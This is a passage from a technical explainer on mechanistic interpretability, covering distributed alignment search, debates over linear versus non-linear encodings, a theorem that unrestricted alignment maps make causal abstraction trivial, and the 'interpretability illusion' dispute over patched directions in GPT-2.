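The same check gave a different result in a language task. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, as with "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for the variable "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation could recover the first word's identity from that subspace, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. They conclude that the layer stored the two words and had not yet computed the relation between them. Swapping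 both words also swaps their relation, so a perfect IIA for a variable may mean only that the network has stored the information needed to compute it.

### Scaling the search to Alpaca

DAS still left researchers to guess k, the size of the subspace, which has thousands of possible values in a large layer. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced a version that learns k as well. It starts with soft boundaries, which let a coordinate come partly from the source and partly from the base, and sharpens them during learning until each coordinate comes wholly from one or the other. They applied it to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model with 4,096 activations per token in each layer. A rotation of that size has 16.8 million adjustable numbers.

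The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four high-level models that each solve the task. The first checks the price against the lower bound as an intermediate step, the second checks it against both bounds, the third uses the price's distance from the interval's midpoint, and the fourth passes on the whole interval as one variable.

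| High-level model | Best IIA | Floor (random rotation) | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 80% |
| Both bounds | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 72% |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 25% |
| Whole interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 30% |

A rotation learned with one price range also worked on another, with an IIA of 0.95, and it largely still worked when the answer words changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". In a control search on an untrained network of the same size, the best IIA was 0.69, compared with 0.66 for always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero when the inputs changed. The tests on new prompts are therefore stronger evidence than the headline score, since a search with millions of adjustable numbers can find a little accidental structure.

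The successful variables each took up 5–10% of the layer, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions, although each had only two values. This encoding is linear in the sense that each variable occupies a flat subspace, but it uses far more than one direction per concept. Wu and colleagues warn that a failed search doesn't prove a variable is absent, partly because their method could miss one with a highly non-linear encoding.

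### A variable that no rotation can isolate

Rotation is one case of a more general operation called translation, which replaces a causal model's variables with a new set that carries exactly the same information. In their philosophical paper, Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a circuit, M*, that answers the shape task in an odd way. Write XNOR(a, b) for the rule that gives 1 if a and b are equal and 0 otherwise, which is how the original equality circuit computes B₁, B₂ and C. M* instead has

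D₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂),
D₂ = XNOR(XNOR(A₁, A₂), XNOR(A₃, A₄)), and
C = D₂.

D₂ takes all four inputs directly and computes the final answer, which C copies. D₁ is the same as B₁. M* has no variable for B₂, "second pair same", but we can recover it as XNOR(D₁, D₂). This works because D₂ equals B₂ when the first pair matches and is the opposite of B₂ when it doesn't. Each circuit can therefore be translated into the other without losing information.

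Interventions are harder to translate. Suppose we want to set "first pair same" to 0 in M*. Fixing D₁ to 0 is not enough, because D₂ doesn't depend on D₁ and would go on using A₁ and A₂. We also need a new rule for D₂, one that leaves B₂ as it was. With D₁ at 0, XNOR(D₁, D₂) is the opposite of D₂. For this to equal XNOR(A₃, A₄), D₂ must be 1 exactly when A₃ and A₄ differ. On the input (1,1,0,0), where both pairs match, the possibilities are:

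| Operation on M* | D₁ | D₂ | B₂, recovered as XNOR(D₁, D₂) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fix D₁ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fix D₁ to 0 and rewrite D₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Setting B₁ to 0 in the original circuit leaves B₂ at 1 and changes C to 0, which matches only the last row. Fixing D₁ alone leaves the answer unchanged and accidentally alters B₂.

No linear map would have helped here. If the values of D₁ and D₂ are plotted as the corners of a square, B₂ is 1 at two opposite corners and 0 at the other two, so no straight line separates its values. M* is a short algorithm with a variable that lacks a linear encoding, and one can reasonably doubt whether M* computes "second pair same" at all.

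### Laws that interventions must obey

If operations as elaborate as rewriting D₂ count as setting a variable, we need some standard for what setting a variable means. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues supply one by listing the laws that ordinary interventions obey:

- Order doesn't matter for different variables. Setting X and then Y gives the same model as setting Y and then X.
- For the same variable, the later setting overrides the earlier one. Setting X to 3 and then to 5 is the same as setting X to 5.

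A collection of operations with this structure is an intervention algebra. Setting the digits of a number is an example. Starting from 472, we can set the tens digit to 3 and the units digit to 9 in either order and get 439. Setting the tens digit to 3 and then to 5 gives 452, the same as setting it to 5 directly. The digits behave like separate variables even though a computer may store them as a single number. By contrast, reversing whatever value the rule gives does not set a variable, because doing it twice restores the original rule.

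The operations on M* pass, as long as each one is applied to the rules currently in place. Suppose we first set B₂ to 0, by making D₂ the opposite of D₁, and then set B₁ to 0. The second operation must keep B₂ at 0 rather than restore its dependence on A₃ and A₄, so we end with D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1. The opposite order gives the same result.

Geiger and colleagues prove that every invertible translation yields operations that obey both laws. The laws therefore rule out muddled interventions but don't determine which encodings to allow, since they permit any invertible map, from a rotation to a highly contorted non-linear one. That choice has to be based on evidence about how networks store information.

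### Why linear encodings are common

One reason to expect linear encodings is that a layer usually begins with weighted sums of the previous activations, so it can read any direction in a single step, while it would need extra computation to read B₂ from D₁ and D₂. In their philosophical paper, Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear encodings of variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and several other tasks. But they add that this research assumes linearity from the start. The studies show that linear maps often work, but not that networks have no other kind of encoding.

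A variable can look non-linear because the researcher has chosen a different variable from the one the network stores. This happened with a small model trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Kenneth Li and co-workers reported in 2023 that the model had a non-linear representation of the board. Neel Nanda and co-workers then found a linear one by asking whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. A disc is black exactly when "this disc is mine" and "black is to move" have the same truth value, which is also how the variables of M* are related.

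In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) ask when training should produce linear encodings. For example, objects might vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Each of the four combinations has an average activation vector in a given layer. Subtracting the average for red circles from the average for red squares gives one shape direction, and doing the same for blue objects gives another. The score α is the cosine of the angle between these directions. If α = 1, they are parallel and shape has a linear encoding. A classifier trained to recognise shape from red objects alone then tends to work on blue ones too.

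The averages contain a part S that depends only on shape and an interaction part that depends on the combination of shape and colour. The two shape directions are proportional to S plus the interaction and S minus the interaction. If these parts are perpendicular, and ν is the squared size of the interaction divided by the squared size of S, then

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

Yang and colleagues solve the training process exactly for a network with two layers of weights and no non-linear steps, assuming that its output layer is always optimal and that the data are suitably symmetrical. At the end of training,

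α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x is the ratio for the raw inputs and ν_y is the ratio for the target outputs. If both are 0.25, α ends at 0.6. If the targets name shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α reaches 1, however tangled the inputs are (as long as ν_x is finite). If the targets depend almost entirely on the combination, ν_y is very large and α approaches −1, so the shape direction for red objects is the reverse of the one for blue.

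They also report that deeper networks produce better-aligned directions and that non-linear steps such as ReLU weaken the alignment, an effect they observed in the language model Gemma 4. But the exact formula is for networks without non-linear steps, which are far simpler than language models. Such networks can't even solve the shape task from separate codes for the two comparisons, which is the case where DAS found linear encodings. The theory still makes it plausible that linearity is a matter of degree and depends on the data.

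### Onions and circles

The clearest exception is the "onion" code that Csordás and co-workers found in recurrent networks. In this code, a symbol's position sets the scale of its vector. Suppose the scales for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. If the same symbol is in the first and third positions, the coordinate along its direction is 1.01. Because both positions share that direction, swapping the coordinate changes both, and no linear subspace encodes the third position alone.

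Days and months have a gentler kind of curvature. Language models arrange them in circles, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the arrangement from how often words occur together. They start with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a simple model learns for each word from the words around it. Earlier work had shown that these lists reproduce the main patterns (eigenvectors) in a table whose entry for words i and j is roughly

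log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is how often the two occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are how often each occurs at all. Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the time between them. Moving every month forward by one then leaves the table unchanged, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. Up to a common factor, a month at position x on the yearly cycle, which runs from −1 to 1, gets the coordinates

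a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

The first pair traces a circle. The later pairs add smaller ripples, because the amplitudes a₁, a₂, … shrink when co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the time between months. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in language models too. They also found that the shapes persisted in word embeddings after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, presumably because many other words vary with the seasons. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the derivation from cycles to other groups, and accounts for a spherical encoding of objects in the night sky. In these cases an algebraic regularity in the data predicts the shape of the encoding, which is not a line.

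Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether models use this geometry by intervening on Llama 3.1 8B while it answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, drew a smooth curve through the averages, and replaced the model's activations with points along it. Moving along the curve shifted the probability through neighbouring days in order. Moving along a straight line between two days made the probability jump between days that are not adjacent, and near the middle an unrelated word sometimes became more likely than any day. This makes sense if the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, because the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is then only about a fifth of the radius from the centre, so it is almost equally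 close to every day.

They obtained similar results for months, letters and ages. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related failure when a model's output is a bell-shaped distribution over numbers. Moving the model's activations in a straight line shifted the average but also widened the distribution, while moving them along the curve preserved the distribution's shape.

### Has anyone found a non-linear variable in a language model?

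Geiger and colleagues state in their philosophical paper that there is no known example of a non-linear encoding of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. The work on curved representations doesn't overturn this, because a circle lies in a flat plane. An experimenter can replace Tuesday with Friday by swapping that plane's coordinates, without visiting the points in between. The curvature matters when moving gradually from one day to the other. In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues cite the Llama study, which Geiger also co-wrote, and evidently don't consider it a counterexample.

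The Llama experiment could not have settled the question anyway. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves after reducing the activations to a 64-dimensional subspace, which is itself flat. They also replaced a layer's whole activation vector at the chosen position, so they did not isolate the day from everything else stored there. Their results still count against the strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept has a single direction and the distance along that direction is the concept's strength.

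Other evidence gives more reason to doubt the statement. Sutter and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that report non-linear encodings, some of them about numbers in language models. Non-linear methods also did better at locating variables in the 2025 competition on the MIB benchmark. These are reasons to look further, but a higher score for a more flexible map is not yet a counterexample. The lack of a counterexample is not strong evidence for linearity either, since most searches have used linear maps. A search with non-linear maps would be fairer, but under mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it.

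## Why allowing every possible encoding makes the test empty

Interchange interventions, which are meant to identify the algorithm a network uses, cannot do so if the alignment map may be any invertible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. Even an algorithm the network does not use then has an IIA of 100% for every interchange intervention, including nested ones, where the source run itself contains an intervention.

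### The five assumptions

- The inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends (mathematicians call such a set countable). This holds for texts, which are finite strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and for digital images of a fixed size.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so no two inputs produce the same activations.
- Every answer is reachable from every layer. Some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give that answer, without a tie.
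- The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have a coordinate of its own, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and each layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The hand-built shape network breaks the second assumption. Its first hidden layer encodes only the differences within each pair, so (0,0,1,0) and (1,1,1,0) produce the same activations. No map, however flexible, could recover the first shape from that layer, so an experimenter could still refute the claim that the layer stores it.

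Networks that discard information so cleanly may be unusual. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely discards nothing. Two inputs can collide, meaning they produce the same activations at some layer, only if a randomly drawn weight equals one exact value, which has probability zero. A countable list of inputs has only countably many pairs, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero. The proof assumes infinitely precise numbers and doesn't cover trained models. They also searched for collisions among 1.28 million random inputs to the small networks in their shape experiments, repeated the search with ten random seeds, and found none.

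The third assumption can fail in language models, because a narrow final layer may be unable to make every token in a large vocabulary the top choice. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Andreas Grivas and co-workers, which found that this failure is rare in practice.

### How the proof works

Suppose a network solves the shape task with two shapes, and one of its layers has three units and activates differently on each of the sixteen inputs. We want to "show" that this layer holds B₁ and B₂, the two comparisons in the equality circuit.

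We first give each input a serial number, for instance by reading it as binary, so that (1,1,0,0) is 12 and (1,0,0,1) is 9. The alignment map replaces the layer's activations on an input with three copies of that input's serial number. The first copy is the coordinate for B₁, the second is the coordinate for B₂, and the third is spare. We can work out B₁ from its coordinate, since 12 stands for an input whose first pair matches and 9 for one whose first pair differs.

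Next we swap the coordinate for B₁:

| Run | Coordinate for B₁ | Coordinate for B₂ | Spare coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,0,0) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Source (1,0,0,1) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Base with B₁ from the source | 9 | 12 | 12 |

An ordinary run always gives three equal numbers, so (9,12,12) never occurs in one, and we are free to choose which activations it maps back to. From the list we can tell which inputs were the source and the base, and so work out the algorithm's prediction. B₁ is 0 on the source and B₂ is 1 on the base, so the equality circuit predicts "not same". We then pick unused activations that make the rest of the network output "not same", and map (9,12,12) back to them. Doing this for every mixed list gives an IIA of 100%.

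The rival circuit, which compares A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, gives the same answers as the equality circuit when there are two shapes. On this base and source, all of its comparisons come out as "different", so after the swap it predicts "same". To confirm the rival instead, we let (9,12,12) stand for activations from which the network outputs "same". This requires no change to the network, because the map carries out the algorithm's remaining steps and the network only outputs the result.

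The full proof must handle infinitely many inputs, so it needs infinitely many serial numbers and, for each answer, infinitely many unused activations. Both are available because there are more real numbers than items in any countable list. If one setting of the activations gives an answer without a tie, every setting close enough to it gives the same answer, because the network's outputs change continuously. An algorithm's variables may also sit in different layers, so the proof goes through the layers in turn. No layer loses information, so the state each new map receives still determines which base and which sources produced it.

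Sutter and colleagues describe this as "a form of extreme overfitting". *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that an exact match under interventions shows that two models agree, but not where the larger one represents each variable. In the example, each of the three coordinates, including the one for B₁, holds the whole input.

### Learning such maps for small networks

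The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a map from a limited number of examples. To test this, Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiment on the shape task with groups of neurons, with rotations, and with reversible networks. A reversible network is a neural network whose input can be computed exactly from its output. It can therefore serve as a non-linear alignment map, and adding layers or width makes it more flexible. The network they were explaining was again small, with three hidden layers. They trained each map on 1.28 million interventions and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

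With rotations, the IIA for the equality circuit fell sharply in the third hidden layer, as in the original study, but it was close to perfect in all three layers with a ten-layer reversible network. The earlier finding that the two comparisons are no longer separately available in the third layer is therefore about linear encodings.

They also tried a network that still had its random starting weights and so couldn't do the task. In the best of five runs, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer. Always giving the same answer would score about 50%, so the map covered about three fifths of the gap between 50% and 100%.

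In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues used networks whose algorithm was known. The input is three pairs, and the answer is yes if the first two pairs both match or the last two both match. One algorithm computes these two conditions separately and then checks whether either holds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the outer pairs does. Both algorithms give the same answer on every input. The researchers trained a separate network to use each algorithm, by forcing chosen neurons in its second hidden layer to hold that algorithm's variables.

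When the map was limited to neurons or rotations, the algorithm they had trained into a network scored perfectly in that layer, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. With a reversible network as the map, the difference almost disappeared in the first network and disappeared completely in the second. This is stronger evidence of a practical problem with flexible maps than the proof is, because the right answer was known and a map of manageable size hid it. The linear maps had an advantage, though, because the researchers had placed each variable in its own neurons.

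One hypothesis stayed near 50% with every map. It was that a layer stores the first shape, so that swapping the stored shape would change the first comparison accordingly. The information was present, since no two inputs produced the same activations. But inputs with the same results on both comparisons could be very close together. In the third hidden layer, the closest such pair was about 0.0003 apart, while the closest pair with different results was about 0.015 apart. In the raw inputs, the two distances differed only by a factor of about two.

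A map would have to magnify these tiny differences to use them. The reversible network could fit the first-shape hypothesis on a training set of 1,000 interventions, with an IIA of over 0.99. When trained on the full 1.28 million, it never got above 0.55, even on the training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that it probably lacked the capacity for such a complicated function. So a test that uses a limited non-linear map can still reject some hypotheses, depending on the map's size and how easily it can extract the relevant information from the network being studied.

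### Language models that cannot do the task

For the indirect-object task, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Their high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second of the two people named at the start. This high-level model then outputs the other name.

The experiments used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and replaced half the coordinates of a middle layer. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a reversible network aligned the algorithm with all four. With random starting weights, the IIA was 100% at every size. After training, the 31M and 70M models scored lower than they had with random weights, perhaps because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions.

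These models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, that the network solves the task. They can still score high, probably because every scored run includes an intervention. The map can then rewrite the network's state in each run, and the network's answers without an intervention are never scored. A researcher can easily guard against this by checking that the network does the task before looking for the algorithm.

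The saved copies of the 410M model show that simpler maps work better as training goes on. The model begins to do the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. A rotation came close only for the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the view that the model stores the variable linearly, but they concede that they can't justify this intuition formally. They also note that the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

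The test sentences in these experiments were new, but they reused names from training. Sutter and colleagues ran a further test on the 410M model with separate sets of names for training and testing. Even the flexible map now failed on the random model, but it was still perfect on the trained model, where the rotation did reasonably well. In the main text, they say only that the learned map fails to generalise to new names, but in the appendix they report this failure for the random model alone.

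Sutter and colleagues present their experiments as showing that these maps can be learned in practice, but Geiger and colleagues write in their philosophical paper that the necessary operations could not even be learned with multi-layered reversible networks. They don't say which experiment they mean. Their description fits the first-shape hypothesis, where the reversible network lacked the capacity, but not the equality circuit, the three-pair task or the Pythia models, where reversible networks reached perfect or near-perfect scores. Training them could still be difficult. For the random 31M model, the map made no progress for thousands of steps and then improved suddenly.

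### An older argument about physical objects

Philosophers had met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. Hilary Putnam gave an early answer in 1967, which was that the object's states must map onto the states of a computational model so that changes in one mirror changes in the other. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this requirement is far too easy to meet. Suppose a rock passes through four different states as it warms up, and a machine goes through states A, B, A and B. If we label the rock's first and third states A and the other two B, then by this standard the rock has run the machine's program. Philosophers call these triviality arguments.

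David Chalmers replied that the states of a computation have parts. A system implements the computation only if it divides into corresponding parts whose causal relations match those in the computation, including in situations that never arose. The labels on the rock describe a single sequence of events and don't specify what would have happened if one part had been in a different state.

This defence does not block the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. Each variable has its own coordinate, and interchange interventions test exactly the "what if" claims that are false of the rock. Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument, and think it plausibly applies to every earlier causal account of implementation. But the proof works only because the experimenter may define new parts instead of using ones the network already has, such as its neurons. Chalmers's requirement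 therefore needs a rule about which parts are allowed, which amounts to deciding which alignment maps are allowed.

### Asking an explanation to predict new behaviour

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They keep a notion of implementation that allows any invertible re-description of the activations, and they hold that explaining a system causally means answering "what if" questions about it and showing how to control it. The contrived maps fully meet this standard, because they give perfect control and let an experimenter change one variable without disturbing the others. Geiger and colleagues even suggest reading the proof as a method for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm.

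But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. We usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training. The tasks are also open-ended. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If we explain this by the equality circuit, we should expect the child to cope when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the internal state we called "second pair same" stood at most for sameness among faces. Geiger and colleagues treat the odd circuit M* in the same way. It implements the equality circuit in the thin sense, and our reluctance to say so is a doubt about whether the claim would explain anything.

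Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Jing Huang and co-workers used linear maps to find variables, then used those variables to predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as the price task with Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues expect such predictions to work only if the encoding is native to the way the network operates. With a contrived encoding, there is no reason to think that a new kind of input will be mapped to the right value of the variable.

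This reply deals well with networks that can't do the task. The algorithm predicts that a random Pythia model will answer correctly, and the model doesn't. The experiment with new names also supports the reply, because it distinguished the trained model from the random one, while the flexible map's IIA on familiar names did not.

The reply is less convincing for networks that succeed. The theorem covers every input on the list, including those nobody has tried yet. If the network solves the whole task, some contrived map works perfectly on all of it, so requiring only that some map hold on new inputs excludes nothing. The requirement can exclude maps only if a researcher must find the map from a limited sample. The result then depends partly on the learning method and on which inputs count as new. For the random Pythia model, the map still worked on new sentences but failed on new names.

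Even when a network passes such a test, the map may be doing the computation instead of the network. In the shape task, the flexible map reached over 80% on a random network, even though the test inputs contained new shapes that were not in its training data. The map had presumably learned to compare shapes by itself, and a comparison works on new shapes as well as old ones.

Prediction also can't distinguish between algorithms that always give the same output. A third shape can tell the equality circuit and its rival apart, but the two algorithms for the three-pair task are logically equivalent, so watching the network solve more examples will never tell us which one it uses. Its mistakes or its behaviour after further training might, but we would also need a theory of how each algorithm would fail or change. The reply gives a sensible account of what makes an explanation useful, but it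 doesn't restore the interchange test, which was meant to decide between algorithms with the same outputs.

### Putting a price on the map

We could instead allow flexible maps but penalize their complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes. A powerful probe may learn to compute a property from raw information in the activations, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what the network has computed. They list several remedies from that debate, none of which settled it.

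In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does well, it can memorise, so its score on the real property deserves less credit. Aryaman Arora and co-workers have since applied this method to causal abstraction. For alignment maps, the control could be a high-level variable with an arbitrary rule. The map in the proof would score 100% on both the real variable and the control, so it would earn no credit. But a map that has learned to compare shapes would pass, because it relies on a simple rule rather than memory. A random network is a better control for that case. In the 410M Pythia model, the eight-layer map fails this control but the rotation passes.

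Tiago Pimentel and co-workers suggested in 2020 that researchers report the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity. For alignment maps, this would mean plotting the best IIA at each level of flexibility, much as Sutter and colleagues do with maps of different depths. The curve would show how much the IIA depends on the map's flexibility. It would not settle how much flexibility to allow, and its shape would depend on whether we measure complexity in layers, width or adjustable numbers. If one algorithm does better with simple maps and another does better with moderately complex ones, the curves cross and neither algorithm is clearly better.

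Description length, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov applied to probes in 2020, combines the two quantities in one number:

total cost = length of the map + length of a list of its errors.

Both lengths are in bits, so a more complex map is better only if it removes enough errors to offset its extra length. The map in the proof is a lookup table. With sixteen inputs and one variable to swap, it needs an entry for each of the 16 × 15 = 240 pairs of different inputs. With 1,000 inputs, it needs 999,000 entries. A rotation of a 16-unit layer is a table of 256 numbers, however many inputs there are. The proof's map is therefore too long for any large task. A map that compares shapes itself is much shorter, but it should still be longer than one that reads off a comparison the network has already made. On this view, the extra length measures the part of the algorithm that the map performs instead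 of the network. However, the length also depends on the code used to write the map down, and a network might use an encoding that takes many bits to describe.

A fourth remedy is to find the encoding without supplying the expected answers. Collin Burns and colleagues did this for probes in a 2023 paper. A map learned without the algorithm's predictions cannot be fitted to them, but it may pick out variables that are not part of the algorithm.

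Sutter and colleagues don't endorse any of these as a general solution. They advise researchers to decide case by case, and to use linear maps where they have reason to expect a linear encoding. The test therefore requires simple structure only in the sense that some restriction on the encoding has to come from outside the test. The high-level model can be any length, and the task needs no algebraic regularity. A linear restriction is one choice among several, and if researchers choose it, the test can't count as independent evidence that the encoding is linear.

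*Parasite Features*, a later paper, reports that more expressive maps make spurious causal routes more likely, but it still recommends trying them on challenging tasks when simple maps fail. In one of its examples, a map lets the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. English verbs agree with their subjects in number, not gender, so we have good reason to distrust that map whatever its IIA. A linguist can supply this kind of restriction before the search begins, limiting which variables may influence which without requiring the encoding to be linear. This works only for tasks we already know that much about.

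## Ruling out effects that the intervention itself creates

Limiting the alignment map to rotations or other linear maps excludes lookup tables like the one in the theorem's proof, but a successful patch may still not have found something the network uses. Patching changes the activations, and this change can produce the predicted output through a pathway that carries no signal when the network runs normally.

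### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen when a researcher patches a single direction. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let a and b be a layer's activations on the source and the base. The patch measures how far each extends along v and moves the base by the difference:

b_new = b + (v·a − v·b)v.

Patching the source's value along a direction v into the base changes the output as predicted only if source and base differ along v and movement along v affects the output. A direction that encodes the variable has both properties, but v can also get them by combining two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, meaning that activations differ along it between inputs but nothing downstream depends on it. The other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but has the same value on every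 input. If v lies halfway between them, the difference along the disconnected direction makes patching push the activations along the dormant one, which can change the output.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. In normal runs, h₃ carries the number, h₁ is disconnected from the output, and h₂ is dormant. Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The activations are (5,0,5) and (1,0,1), which differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂. The patch therefore adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, which gives (3,2,1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h₃, although h₃ did not change.

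Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. In this model, the S-Inhibition Heads send the Name Movers a signal about which of the two name positions to avoid. The MLP of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. It has 3,072 hidden units, but the weights after them produce only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect downstream. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for name position in this MLP and another in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every component adds its output.

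The experiment measured what percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation can use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole component | −8% | 123.6% |

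For the residual stream, the middle row keeps the part that can affect where the Name Movers attend, and all three patches work. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model give the right answer.

Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The effect was even stronger than with the trained MLP, so it depends on the MLP's position in the network rather than on what it has learned. They therefore expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components.

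The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about editing facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and co-workers introduced ROME, which changes a model's answer to a factual question by slightly editing one MLP's weights. Peter Hase and co-workers later found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL with interventions on a single direction, and these had almost no effect without the direction's disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant route, which means its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

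### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as a normal feature of distributed representations, and argue that the test for illusions would also rule out good explanations. Their example is the direction of h₃ in the copying network, (0, 0, 1), which both sides accept as faithful. One part of this direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

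That result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 first, because they patch along its direction. After rescaling, the patched activations are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the faithful direction passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here rescaling removes it. The illusory direction passes too, so the example doesn't vindicate the test either. A network with one output depends on only one direction of its hidden layer, and every rescaled remainder is that direction (or its reverse). The test can be informative only where later computation uses many directions, as it does after GPT-2's MLP.

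Wu and colleagues are still right that a faithful direction may have a disconnected part, so finding such a part doesn't show that a direction is unfaithful. Makelov and colleagues also concede that their labels are artificial in the copying network, where rotating the hidden layer lets the illusory direction take over h₃'s role. For GPT-2, they rely on the boundaries between components, because a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's units with the residual stream. They think it unlikely that every MLP along the route contains two directions for name position whose effects cancel, which would be an alternative explanation, and the result with random weights supports them.

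The reply's practical objection is stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's prediction as intended only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, so the MLP direction fails when judged by IIA. Wu and colleagues got similar figures when they repeated the experiment. They add that the logit difference can halve without changing the model's behaviour, as when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In GPT-2, however, the average logit difference was about 3.3, and losing 46.7% of it lowers the odds of the right name over the wrong one from roughly 27 to 1 to 6 to 1. Several heads share the position signal, so one component could matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

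Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only return the source's answer. The indirect-object experiment avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

Spurious directions sometimes have a high IIA, so a high score for the MLP direction is not reassuring, although a low score is a good reason to reject it.

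### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues generalise the illusion to directions that the network may use for something else. They define two kinds of direction, measuring positions along each from a central zero point:

- A discriminative direction separates inputs by some feature. Activations lie above a threshold δ_disc along it when the input has the feature, and below −δ_disc when it doesn't.
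- A steering direction controls some property of the output. Activations above a threshold δ_steer produce one kind of output, and activations below −δ_steer produce the other.

An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it links a discriminative direction to a steering direction that works independently of it in the network, so that the network appears to have a variable connecting the two. Sutter and colleagues don't define independence exactly, but they give two conditions that they think are generally enough. The features should be unrelated in the data, and moving along the discriminative direction should not shift the boundary on the steering direction.

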